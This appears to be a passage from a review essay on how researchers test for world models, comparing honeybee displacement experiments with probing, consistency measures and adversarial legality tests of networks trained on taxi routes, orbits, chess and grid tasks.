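Researchers can make that choice by testing a bee that has learned of a feeder from another bee's dance. The waggle dance indicates the direction and distance of food from the hive. A recruit that has followed a dance but never visited the feeder has no stored view that it associates with the food. It may have flown over the place while exploring, but it can't use view matching alone to identify which of its stored views belongs to the place the dancer indicated.

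In 2023, Wang, Menzel and colleagues reported catching such recruits as they left the hive and releasing them elsewhere. If a dance communicates only a flight instruction, a displaced recruit should fly the instructed course and search around the wrong place, but if it communicates a location, a recruit that recognises the release site should head for the real feeder. The recruits first flew much as the dance indicated, but their later searching was shifted towards the feeder's true location. This shift is difficult to explain by either view matching or a bare flight instruction.

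The shift towards the feeder is easier to explain by stored vectors. A bee that recognised the release site could add its home vector from there to the vector it learned from the dance, though a bee that could do this for many familiar places would in effect have a map. The shift was also only a tendency. A bee that gives up and drifts back towards the hive may come closer to the feeder without looking for it, so the interpretation depends heavily on where the release site is relative to the hive and the feeder.

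In a related experiment Menzel describes, bees trained at one feeder. The researchers then closed it for two or three days, and afterwards the bees followed dances for another feeder. Some flew directly between the two sites, with no landmarks at either to guide them. Vector subtraction like Cruse and Wehner's predicts the same shortcut, provided that a bee can use a vector from a dance as it uses one from its own flight.

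Wang, Mach and colleagues (2025), in *Waggle-dance-recruited honeybees expect landscape structures*, asked whether recruits expect to see particular features on the way. They released recruits at sites with and without a path like the one the bees knew. According to a summary by the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025), bees that could see the familiar kind of path flew about as far and as straight as recruits released at the hive. Bees that could not see one flew farther and less directly, and searched a wider area.

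The researchers conclude that a recruit combines the dance with a cognitive map. The result shows that recruits use more than the flight instruction. But any bee may fly straighter when it has a line on the ground to follow, and in the gravel-road experiment bees followed paths that only resembled the right one. Showing that a recruit *expects* the path would require comparing bees that had explored a landscape with such a path to bees that had not, with both groups released in the same place.

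### The honeybee detour

Hadjitofi and colleagues instead used tunnels to remove as much of the landscape as possible and test how well a bee can navigate by its vector alone. The tunnels had a random pattern of black and white squares on the walls and floor. Bees judge distance by how much of the scene moves past them, so they perceive a flight of a few metres past this pattern as several hundred. A fine black mesh over the tunnel let the bees see the sky but hid nearby landmarks.

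After the two-metre detour, a camera below the exit filmed each bee against the sky. The bee was in view for only about 0.8 seconds, which left little time to look for landmarks. The researchers used detours of 30 and 45 degrees to either side for experienced foragers and 30 degrees for recruits. They also tested a straight tunnel, in case bees tend to turn on leaving any tunnel, and the average course still pointed towards where the feeder should have been. When the detour was 60 or 90 degrees, bees often flew back and forth inside the tunnel instead of through it, with their bodies turned roughly towards the feeder.

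Foragers that had visited the feeder many times flew courses almost as scattered as those of recruits. But many foragers were fairly consistent when the researchers tested them repeatedly, which suggests that each had its own slightly wrong idea of where the food was. The dances were also inaccurate. Nearly all of the 24 foragers whose dances the researchers analysed indicated a direction more than 60 degrees off at least once or twice.

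The experiment shows that bees can correct for a detour without help from the landscape, which supports path integration in flight but not a map. It also suggests that following a vector gets a bee only to the general area of the food, and that bees that find a small dish in a field must also be using something else. This could be a map, a systematic search, a smell or a familiar view.

A longer detour would make it easier to tell whether bees take a shortcut to the feeder or resume their original compass course. If a feeder is at distance D, and the detour has length ℓ and angle δ, a bee that takes the shortcut must turn by

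δ + arctan[ ℓ sin δ / (D − ℓ cos δ) ]

while a bee that resumes its original course turns by δ. With the feeder at the same distance, a six-metre detour at 45 degrees would separate the two turns by about 27 degrees, instead of the seven degrees in the experiment. The researchers suggest longer detours for this reason, but expect that it might be harder to get bees to fly them.

### Rules for designing a displacement test

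The bee experiments suggest some rules that apply to any navigator, including a network.

Cheeseman and colleagues chose a manipulation that separated a map from sun-based vectors, but they did not ask what view matching would predict. If they had, they would have seen that their expected result could not prove that bees use a map. Experimenters should therefore list every rival explanation and its predictions before choosing a test. The list should include combinations, since a bee may use a vector first and views later. *The internal maps of insects*, Webb's review, finds that a small set of mechanisms with no links between views and vectors accounts for a wide range of insect behaviour, though not all of it, so those mechanisms are a reasonable place to start.

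Then choose conditions in which the rivals disagree by more than the animals' normal scatter. One such test would combine the clock shift with the dance. Suppose a recruit has followed a dance, and the experimenter shifts its clock and releases it at a familiar place. If it has already put the feeder's location on a map tied to the landscape, it should head for the real feeder. If it adds sun-based vectors, it should go wrong by a predictable angle, and if it only matches views, it should have no way to pick out the feeder. (A control group would have to show that the anaesthetic doesn't make bees forget the dance.)

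Experimenters should also measure the information available at the test site rather than assume they have removed it. For bees, this means recording panoramas at flying height from the hive, the feeder and the release sites, including the ground, and reducing them to the resolution of a bee's eye. A program that only matches views can then predict where a bee would fly if it did the same. The most useful release sites are those where the program fails or heads in the wrong direction but a bee could still recognise its surroundings. The program needs the views the bee has actually had, so it helps to use bees that have made only one exploratory flight, as Degen and colleagues did.

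A finding of no difference needs care because small samples often produce one even when a difference exists. Suppose the anaesthetic had lowered the return rate from 85% to 65%. With 24 treated bees and 13 controls, an ordinary significance test would miss this drop about 70% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the researchers would have needed about 70 bees in each group. Anyone whose argument depends on two groups being alike should state in advance how large a difference would matter and collect enough data to rule out a difference of that size.

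## Displacement tests for networks

An experimenter can carry a bee to a new place in a dark box, but a network that reads only a list of moves can reach an unfamiliar state only through those moves. To displace the network, a researcher gives it legal but unusual moves that lead to a state its training routes would not have reached, then checks whether it continues correctly.

The moves must be legal because otherwise there is no right answer to check against. Using legal moves also gives the test an advantage over the dark box. The network receives every move, so it could in principle compute the exact position, and missing information can't explain its mistakes.

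A network that tracks the state should do as well after an unusual history as after an ordinary one, while one that relies on resemblance or heuristics should do worse.

### Two consistency conditions

Let *q*(*s*) be the state that a history *s* leads to, and let *C*(*s*) be the set of continuations, of any length, that the network accepts after *s*. If the network tracks the state, two things should be true:

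1. Histories that end in the same state allow the same continuations: if *q*(*s*₁) = *q*(*s*₂), then *C*(*s*₁) = *C*(*s*₂).
2. Histories that end in different states allow different continuations: if *q*(*s*₁) ≠ *q*(*s*₂), then *C*(*s*₁) ≠ *C*(*s*₂).

Suppose the counter on the four-by-four board can no longer legally move off the edge. North-east and east-north lead to the same square, so exactly the same continuations should be legal after both. The histories "east" and "east-east" lead to different squares, but the legal next moves are north, east and west in both cases. The difference appears only in longer continuations, because the counter can go east twice more after "east" but only once more after "east-east".

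Checking only whether a network's next move is legal can miss a serious failure. Vafa and colleagues give an extreme example based on Connect Four, in which players drop disks into seven columns. In their version, the columns are 1,000 disks high and play continues until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

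In 2024 they proposed measures that look further ahead, based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules. The theorem guarantees that any two different states differ in at least one legal continuation, as long as the system's description has no redundant states.

Their *compression* measure takes pairs of histories that lead to the same state and counts how often the network accepts the same continuations after both. Their *distinction* measures take pairs that lead to different states and find the shortest continuations that are legal after one history but not the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network accepts after the history where they are legal and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of the network's own distinctions that are correct. Because a network gives every move some probability,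 they counted a continuation as accepted only if each move in it had a probability above 1%.

### A network trained on taxi routes

Vafa and colleagues applied these measures to networks trained on routes through Manhattan. They generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides and wrote each one as a list of compass directions on a map of 4,580 intersections. One network learned from shortest paths, another from shortest paths on maps with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. Each list began with the origin and destination, and the network learned to predict the next direction.

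By ordinary standards, the networks did very well. Between 96% and 99% of their routes between new pairs of places were valid, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. A probe could usually decode the current intersection from the hidden state. The new measures gave a different picture:

| | Shortest paths | Altered shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
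| Probe finds the intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Distinction recall | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 50% chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 0% | 97% |

In the displacement test, the researchers introduced detours by replacing the network's choice at each turn, with a set probability, with a random legal turn that left the destination reachable. The training routes for the first network averaged about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 68% of routes that long would have no detour, and the network completed 69%. This suggests that a single forced turn was usually enough to make it fail.

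The low distinction scores may exaggerate the problem. A network trained on shortest paths should give very little probability to a legal turn in the wrong direction, and the measure counts this as a mistake about the map. Compression failures are harder to explain this way. The state includes the destination, so a navigator that knew the map and took the shortest route would continue in the same way from a given state, however it had reached that state. But the compression measure is also strict, because it counts two histories as different if even one continuation is just above the 1% cutoff after one history and just below it after the other.

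Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that a network's routes implied. They used the random-walk network, the most robust of the three, and sampled its routes between 6,400 random pairs of places. Their program started from the real intersections and used real streets wherever it could, adding a false street only when a route required one. The resulting map had streets that ran east but were labelled northwest, and many that would need bridges to pass over others. To check whether random errors could explain this, they added such errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

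This control shows that the network's errors were more than occasional random slips. But the program has to fit every route onto a single map, whether or not the network used one to produce them. The drawing summarizes the network's mistakes, and nobody found such a map inside the network.

The results also depend on training. Random walks reach many places by many routes, so a network trained on them has to handle unusual histories, while a network trained on shortest paths never has to recover from a wrong turn. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) returned to the taxi data but changed the training task, training networks to predict several upcoming moves at once. This made hidden states more alike when they led to the same future, as the compression condition requires.

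In a toy example with two routes, A–C–E and B–D–E, training on two steps at a time also had the side effect of strengthening a link from A to D that appeared in neither route, because C and D both lead to E. Zhong and colleagues reduced such illegal shortcuts by also training the network to match its predictions to the hidden states it would have at the later steps. They report that this made the network's routes legal more often and less sensitive to disturbances.

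### From predicting orbits to predicting forces

Researchers can also displace a network by giving it a new task in a familiar world. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems with an *R*² above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect). Newton's laws had generated the orbits, so the researchers tested whether the network would use those laws for a different task.

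They trained the network a little further to output the gravitational force on a planet. For our solar system, they provided the true force at 1% of the points. If the network already represented the quantities in Newton's theory, these few examples should have been enough for it to work out the rest, but its predictions were poor. The researchers then trained it on forces from about 9,000 systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and one of them, cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), doesn't depend on distance.

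The task was feasible. A simple program received the true masses, positions and velocities and made predictions by copying from the most similar examples. The same search recovered Newton's law from those predictions every time.

This is good evidence that the network did not have Newton's model in a form it could easily reuse, but it may have had another model. Kepler, for example, predicted the positions of planets from the shapes of their orbits, long before Newton explained those shapes by a force. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that small changes to a network's design determine which of these models it learns.

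They traced part of the failure to the original network's input format, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, with no initial indication that neighbouring bins were close together. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these words with an *R*² of only about 0.86, and a network that represents distances badly can hardly calculate a force that depends on them.

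Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to make them more robust. When a network could see the last 100 positions, a probe recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). When it could see only the last two, the results were reversed, with about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. The reason is fairly simple. If **r**ₜ is the position at step *t*, Δ*t* is the time between steps and **a**ₜ is the acceleration due to gravity, then approximately

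**r**ₜ₊₁ = 2**r**ₜ − **r**ₜ₋₁ + (Δ*t*)² **a**ₜ

A network given only two positions has to work out the acceleration, while one given a hundred can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. The second method gave more accurate predictions over long periods.

So a network can fail a test for one world model because it has learned a different one. But Liu and colleagues used a simpler version of the task and relied on probes, so they did not test whether the network would apply the force to a new task.

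### An opponent that looks for mistakes

Random detours may miss a network's weak points. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for them deliberately in chess. They call a network *sound* if, after every legal sequence of moves that does not end the game, the move it chooses is legal. If *W*(*s*) is the set of legal moves after sequence *s*, and *m*(*s*) is the network's choice, soundness requires

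*m*(*s*) ∈ *W*(*s*) for every legal *s* with at least one legal continuation.

Soundness is less demanding than the standard Vafa and colleagues used in 2024, because a sound network can omit many legal moves. It also needs no probability cutoff. Since the definition covers every legal sequence, one counterexample shows that a network isn't sound.

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks of 86 million parameters each, one for every combination of six collections of games and four training methods. Three of the collections consisted of random legal moves, and the other three of games by people or chess engines. One training method was ordinary next-token prediction. Another trained the network to spread its probability evenly over the legal options. The other two added a second task to each of these, which was to report the position of every piece.

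An adversary then played White against each network, always making legal moves, and won if the network replied with an illegal one. Each test began with one of 1,000 ten-move openings from the network's own training data. For the network trained by next-token prediction on ten million random games, the share of games with an illegal reply depended heavily on how the adversary chose its moves:

- **The move that makes an illegal reply most likely: 97%.** The adversary tries each legal move and reads off the highest probability that the network then gives to any illegal reply.
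- **A random legal move: 67%.**
- **The move after which a probe reads the board least accurately: 54%.**
- **The legal move the network considers least likely: 52%.** This is a kind of detour that Vafa and colleagues had also used.
- **The network's own preferred move, corrected if illegal: 17%.**

In ordinary test games, at least 99.75% of the moves by networks trained on the larger collections were legal. This is compatible with illegal moves in 17% of games, because each game has many moves. If 0.25% of a network's moves were illegal, it would have about a 16% chance of making at least one illegal move in a run of 70 moves.

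None of the 24 networks was sound, and the 97% figure shows that legal play can reach the network's weak points from nearly any familiar opening. It does not measure how often the network would fail in normal use, because the adversary can read the network's probabilities and has a whole game in which to steer it towards an error.

Networks trained on human games did much better against the adversary until the games opened with random moves. The strongest adversary won just under 40% of its games against the network trained by next-token prediction on 16 million human games. But people play sensible moves, and a network that imitates them tends to keep the game in positions like those it was trained on. Balogh and Jelasity therefore replaced the usual openings with random legal moves. The adversary won 67% of the games after 20 such moves and 86% after 60. This resembles the result for the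 taxi network trained on shortest paths.

Some of the failures have more to do with the length of the game than with chess. No training game was longer than 150 moves, and many networks became very unreliable past that length, especially those trained to spread their probability over the legal moves. A network could represent the board well up to that point and then fail because it had never processed a game that long. The control histories in a displacement test should therefore be as long as the unusual ones.

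Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that the boards they decoded played no causal role in most of the networks' choices. Attacking the probe was a poor way to cause illegal moves, and training a network to report the board hardly made it better at avoiding them. Even when attacking the probe did cause an illegal move, the decoded board was often right. In the network trained on ten million random games, only 14% of these illegal moves would have been legal on the decoded board. For the rest, a probe could read enough from the hidden state to rule out the move, but the network still made it.

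These tests are indirect, and the probes read only the last layer. An earlier layer might use the board to choose a move, leaving a copy in the last layer that no longer affects anything. Still, the results show that a good probe does not by itself establish that the network is sound.

### A theorem on the other side

Other researchers argue that sufficiently capable systems *must* have world models. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem to this effect for agents, systems that choose actions to achieve goals. By a world model they mean a transition model. The theorem has these premises:

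- The world has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its rules don't change, and the next state depends only on the present state and the action.
- Every state is reachable from every other, and the agent can see the whole state.
- The agent always chooses the same action when it has the same history and goal.
- The agent is competent at every goal made up of at most *n* steps, including either-or goals. Competent means that its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

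If these hold and *n* is greater than 1, anyone who can observe what the agent does for each goal can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability *P*, with an error of at most

|P̂ − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / [(*n* − 1)(1 − δ)] )

The proof uses the agent's choices between bets. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner sometimes gets over a doorsill and sometimes slips back. The experimenter gives it a goal it can meet either by crossing at most 30 times in 100 attempts or by crossing more than 30 times. Its first action commits it to one of these options. A competent robot will choose the more likely one, so the experimenter can vary the number and estimate roughly how often the robot gets across from the point where its choice switches.

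For an event with a probability of 50% and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.25 when *n* = 10 and 0.07 when *n* = 101. For an event with a probability of 1%, the error is at most 0.015 when *n* = 101, but this bound is larger than the probability itself, so even a very competent agent need not have learned about rare events.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent with only one-step goals needs no transition model. Naming a legal next move is much like pursuing a one-step goal, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a world model in a network that does this well.

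Planning a taxi route takes many steps, but the competence premise is very strict there. A given turn on a street map always leads to the same place, so an agent that makes the same choice every time will either always or never reach a given destination from a given start. To satisfy the premise for any δ below 1, it must reach every reachable destination and meet every more complicated goal as well. Networks that got lost after one forced turn were nowhere near this standard. Their failures don't contradict the theorem, because displacement tests check whether a network has the competence the theorem assumes.

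The premise may be stricter than necessary. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions, and each agent failed completely at some goals. A simplified version of their method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and this error fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

A more serious limit is that the theorem concerns only information in the agent's behaviour. An enormous lookup table with the right action for every history and goal would also satisfy it, even with no internal state that stands for the world. Richens and colleagues state that they prove the model is encoded in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan.

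*General Agents Contain World Models* also assumed that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes both assumptions, within limits. For example, if every state looks the same to an agent, its best choices may not depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover them from its behaviour. The 2026 paper also points out that the goals in the original proof mostly test whether an agent can tell which of two events is more likely, and do not require it to move around the world intelligently.

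### What a single failure shows

One illegal move proves that a chess network is not sound. It does not prove that the network has no world model, because an inaccurate or partial model would also produce errors. To tell whether the network has a flawed model or none, a researcher needs to look at the pattern of errors.

An inaccurate world model should produce consistent mistakes. If a network's model wrongly joins two streets, the network should make the same mistake whatever route led to the corner, and one wrong map should account for all its errors. The ants that misread polarised light in the channel experiment made consistent mistakes. The orbit network's errors lacked this consistency, since its predictions implied a different law of gravity for each sample.

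A partial model keeps some differences between states and loses others. Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simple world, where a walker on a line of five positions can step left, step right or stay put. They took networks that always named a legal next move and trained them on 100 new examples, in which each position had a random label, 0 or 1, then repeated this with 100 different sets of labels. A network that uses the position should give the same label to every history that ends at the same position. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating histories with the same position alike and 0.68 for separating different positions. Networks of an older design, which update a running memory after each step, did better, and one scored 0.78 and 0.92.

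In this world, the three middle positions have the same legal next moves. All five types of network were more likely to confuse positions with the same legal moves than positions with different ones. This suggests they had partly learned a coarser description of the world that was enough for their original task.

A world model can also be partial because the network computes only what a question requires. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examined language models that read about objects being moved among boxes and then had to name the contents of one box. A probe at the last word before the answer could not recover the contents of all the boxes. The paper concludes that the models collected the relevant facts once the text specified which box was being asked about, rather than updating a representation of all the boxes as they read. Such a network could answer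 every question correctly without representing the whole state at once.

The taxi network trained on shortest paths and the chess network trained on human games did worse as their input histories became less like their training data. The networks could be relying on resemblance to that data or on local rules, or they could have a local world model, in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's sense, that is accurate only for histories like those in training. The two explanations predict different behavior on such histories. A network with a local model should treat different histories that lead to the same state alike, and changing its internal representation of the state should change its output to match.

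Finally, a network may represent the state correctly and still choose the wrong output, as some of the decoded chessboards suggest.

### Tests of large language models in 2026

The networks in the taxi, orbit and chess experiments had between about 86 million and 1.5 billion parameters and learned only from lists of moves or positions. Today's large language models have far more parameters and train on text that includes maps, rulebooks and physics textbooks. They can also write out intermediate steps before they answer. The small networks' failures and successes don't carry over to these models, so their abilities have to be tested directly.

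Earlier direct tests are now mostly of historical interest. In 2024, GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle that Vafa and colleagues gave it, but scored only 0.21 for compression because it often accepted different further clues after equivalent sets of clues. In a small test in 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received a planet's positions and ten values of the gravitational force, without being told what the values represented. Most of their estimates of the other values were poor.

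Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Grid-Bench*, gave six models a grid of about 250 cells, a set of rules and a list of events, such as moving objects or reflecting a region. The models had to give the complete final grid without tools. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got the entire grid right 95% of the time after one event and 13% of the time after 64.

Even a model that applied the rules almost perfectly would show a similar apparent collapse. If it had a 95% chance of handling each event correctly, and any mistake made the final grid wrong, it would be right only about 4% of the time after 64 events. Sol did better than that. Most of its wrong grids had at most five wrong cells after 16 events, but few did after 64. Models with similar exact scores can also differ in how many cells they get wrong. After eight events, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 were completely right about equally often,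 but on problems that both got wrong, Kimi typically had 14 wrong cells and MiniMax had 67.

Grid-Bench supplies the rules, so it tests whether a model can keep track of a world described to it. Its results are not evidence about what the model learned about the world in training.

How well a model tracks changes depends on their kind as well as their number. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides tracking tasks into four levels, illustrated with program variables. At the first and easiest level, each variable gets a value only once. At the second, a new value can replace the old one. At the third, the new value depends on the old one, as when 5 is added to it. At the fourth, updates involve other variables, as when two variables swap values. Leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well at the first two levels. At the other two, they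 got much worse as the sequences got longer, and they scored close to zero on the hardest problems. A model may therefore pass a displacement test in which each event only overwrites something, but fail one in which events swap things.

In *CIVWORLDBENCH*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used simulated civilizations in the strategy game Freeciv, which let them save a game, change one thing and run it again. They tested eleven language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models forecast how games would continue, inferred hidden facts such as how aggressive a civilization was, and predicted the effects of changes, such as giving a civilization more money. Models that were good at forecasting were not consistently good at the other two tasks.

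Most of the models predicted the direction of a change's effects better than chance, but they predicted the size of those effects poorly. On a scale where a perfect prediction scores 1 and predicting no effect scores 0, nine of the eleven models scored below −0.3 in the main setting. The test also included placebo changes, which should have had little or no effect on the outcome. The models revised their forecasts about as much for these as for real changes. Much of their apparent sensitivity to an intervention was therefore a reaction to being told that something had changed.

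## Decoding the internal state and testing whether it is used

Displacement tests left biologists divided over whether insects have a map. In mammals, recordings from inside the brain persuaded most researchers that there is one. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported neurons in the rat hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. Different *place cells* fire in different places, so anyone who records enough of them can work out where the rat is without looking at it. Biologists have found no equivalent in insects. An insect's compass neurons represent the direction it is facing, which is useful with or without a map.

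Recordings of place cells show that the brain contains information about the animal's position, but not how the brain got this information or whether the animal uses it to navigate. A cell might fire in one corner of a box because the rat recognises the corner, or because its brain has worked out the position from its past movements. The cell might also be responding to time, since hippocampal neurons also fire in sequences that location alone can't explain.

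*Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (Lin, Yiu and Leibold, 2025) describes a simulated agent in which units that tracked elapsed time came to resemble place cells. The agent learned to use visual input to find an invisible reward in a maze. Its memory consisted of sixteen chains of units. When the agent saw a certain visual feature, activity entered one end of a chain and moved along it at a fixed speed, so each unit signalled how long ago the feature had appeared. After training, many of these units were active only in certain parts of the maze, probably because the agent followed habitual routes, so a given delay after seeing a given feature corresponded to a particular place.

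### Reading a hidden state with a probe

The counterpart of such recordings for a network is probing. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used it to look for a literal map of the world in Llama-2, a family of language models with up to 70 billion parameters. They had the names and coordinates of 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places, and proceeded as follows:

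1. Give the model one name at a time and save its hidden state at the last token of the name, separately for each layer.
2. Set some of the places aside for testing.
3. Using the other places, find the weights that best turn the hidden state into a latitude and a longitude.
4. Apply these weights to the test places and compare the results with the true coordinates.

If *h* is the hidden state and *y* the true coordinates, the probe's estimate is ŷ = W*h* + *b*, and the weights W are those that minimise

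Σ ‖*y* − ŷ‖² + λ‖W‖²

The second term penalises large weights, which helps to stop the probe from fitting accidents in its training data. The usual score is

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − ŷ)² / Σ(*y* − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0.

Testing the probe on new places is essential, because a probe with more weights per coordinate than training places can usually fit any coordinates perfectly, including random ones. The largest Llama-2 model has 8,192 numbers in its hidden state, so its probe has 8,192 weights for each coordinate.

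On the test places, the probe trained on the largest model scored 0.91 for the whole world, 0.86 for the United States and 0.36 for New York City. Another probe predicted the year historical figures died, with a score of 0.84. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network barely improved the scores, which suggests that the model encodes the information linearly.

A probe's accuracy depends on which layer it reads. Gurnee and Tegmark's scores rose through the first half of each model and then levelled off. In some networks, accuracy falls again in later layers. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that probes of GPT-OSS-20B for the positions of an agent and its goal in a grid world were most accurate at the middle of the three layers tested. A poor result from one layer is therefore not evidence that the whole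 network lacks the information.

### What the controls rule out

A probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with what the network learned, so researchers use several controls to rule these out.

The simplest check is to train the same kind of probe on the raw input. If it does as well as the probe on the internal state, the fact was already easy to read from the input, and the world model fails the "learned" condition of Li and colleagues.

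Another control is to probe an untrained network of the same design, with random parameters. This network still mixes its input into thousands of new combinations, and a linear probe may extract more from these than from the input itself. On the four-by-four board, for example, the column is not a weighted sum of the moves, but a weighted sum of enough random combinations of moves could approximate it. The control measures how well a probe can do with the network's design alone, before the network is trained.

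The probe might also have memorised its answers. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with *control tasks*. The researcher gives each item, such as each word, a fixed random label and trains a probe to predict the labels. The network can't have learned labels assigned after its training, so the probe can only succeed by learning them itself.

Two of the programs for the four-by-four board show why this matters. One stores the counter's column and row. The other stores a graph of sixteen places with arbitrary names. If the graph program's hidden state has one number for each place, which is 1 when the counter is there and 0 otherwise, a linear probe can read the column perfectly from either program. Suppose each square is then assigned a random number, and a new probe is trained to read it. On the graph program, the probe still scores 1, because it can learn a separate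 weight for each place. On the coordinates program, it scores only about 0.13 on average, because a linear function of two numbers generally can't fit sixteen random values. The geometry that the first probe found in the graph program therefore came from the labels the researcher trained it on.

Leaving whole squares out of the probe's training would also distinguish the two programs. A probe of the coordinates program can decode the column of a held-out square, but a probe of the graph program has no learned weight for that square.

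### Do language models contain a map of the world?

Gurnee and Tegmark recognised that their result might have the same weakness as the graph program's result. If a model represented only which country each place is in, a probe could learn the average latitude and longitude of each country and predict that point for every place in it. The probe would score well across the whole world, even though the model did not represent where any country was.

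They tested this by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so chance would give 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the probe had seen no places in the same country. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. They called this weak evidence that the model represents space, because a model that also grouped countries into larger regions could produce the same pattern. For boroughs of New York City, the error rose from 0.26 to 0.43, close to chance.

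Random coordinates for individual places would be an easy control to pass here, because each place appears only once and a probe can't memorise the random coordinates of the test places. A harder control would move each country to a random spot on the globe and train a probe on the new coordinates. If the probe learned these about as well as the real ones, it would be getting little more from the model than the name of each place's country.

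The most discussed objection is that the statistics of which words occur together already contain a rough geography, because writers mention nearby places together and describe them with similar words. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) had suggested in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* that language models could pick up geography this way. Li and colleagues make the same point about Gurnee and Tegmark's result, and conclude that more work is needed to show that the models had learned a world model.

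*World Properties without World Models* quantifies the objection using static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that summarise which other words each word tends to occur with. A name of several words gets the average of their vectors. These vectors scored between 0.50 and 0.59 on Gurnee and Tegmark's places, depending on the collection used, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for the Llama-2 models.

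A fairer comparison might use vectors for places instead of words, since the word "Paris" can refer to a city in France or one in Texas. Static vectors built from the links between Wikipedia articles, with one vector per article, matched a smaller language model, Pythia-2.8B, on coordinates and the smallest Llama-2 model on years of death.

Whether this makes the geography unlearned depends on what counts as the input. If the input is only the name the model receives, the model must have learned the location in training, because a name doesn't contain a location apart from clues in its spelling. If the input is the whole training text, the geography was already there, and the model may only have compressed it. The success of static vectors shows that a location can be decodable without any computation beyond recording which words occur together. It doesn't show that language models learn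 nothing about places, since static vectors are also a product of training.

The kind of error is more informative than the overall score. The two language models that the paper tested outperformed static word vectors mostly by putting more places in the right country. Neither the language models nor the vectors were good at ordering places within a country, which is the ability a map would add. The larger language model had seven billion parameters, so the result may not hold for today's much larger models.

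Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a successful probe doesn't show that a model uses the locations it encodes. They identified individual neurons that respond to place or time and ran basic interventions on them, but they describe the representations as ingredients of a world model rather than a complete one.

### A floor plan in a robot's memory

A network navigating an unfamiliar house can't rely on associations between place names. Wijmans and colleagues trained a decoder that used their blind robot's final memory to map the open floor within 2.5 metres of its path. The robot's input didn't include the walls, so it could infer one only when it tried to step forward and didn't move as expected. Its memory recorded these collisions, since a linear probe could detect with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused one.

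The researchers scored each floor plan by dividing the area it shared with the true plan by the total area the two plans covered. The plans scored 32.5% on average. When the researchers walked an untrained network along the same paths and trained a decoder on its memory, the resulting plans scored 12.5%.

This control is especially important because the decoder was also a deep network and learned from other houses what houses look like. When the robot had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. Some of the floor plan therefore came from the decoder. But the decoder for the untrained network could learn just as much about houses, so the difference of 20 percentage points must come from what the trained network had stored.

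For a robot with a depth camera, floor plans decoded from the trained network scored 40.1% and those from an untrained network scored 42.9%, although the trained network did better on a different measure. An untrained network evidently passes on enough of the camera's input for a decoder to draw a plan. Without the untrained network as a control, the 40.1% would have suggested that this robot had an even better map than the blind robot.

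When the researchers gave the blind robot's memory to a second robot, the second robot left out detours and also departed from the first one's path. On trips where the first robot had taken a particularly indirect route, the second was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point on that path, and 0.55 metres on the way back, so it must have crossed some floor that the first had never touched. Since one step is 0.25 metres, much of this deviation could come from cutting corners.

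Wijmans and colleagues don't claim that their robot has a cognitive map as O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel defined it in 1978. To meet that definition, the robot would have to reach a goal from any starting point without being given its starting position, but the simulator gave it its position at every step. When the researchers removed this information, the second robot could often complete trips of up to about five metres, but not longer ones.

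### Changing the state to see whether the network uses it

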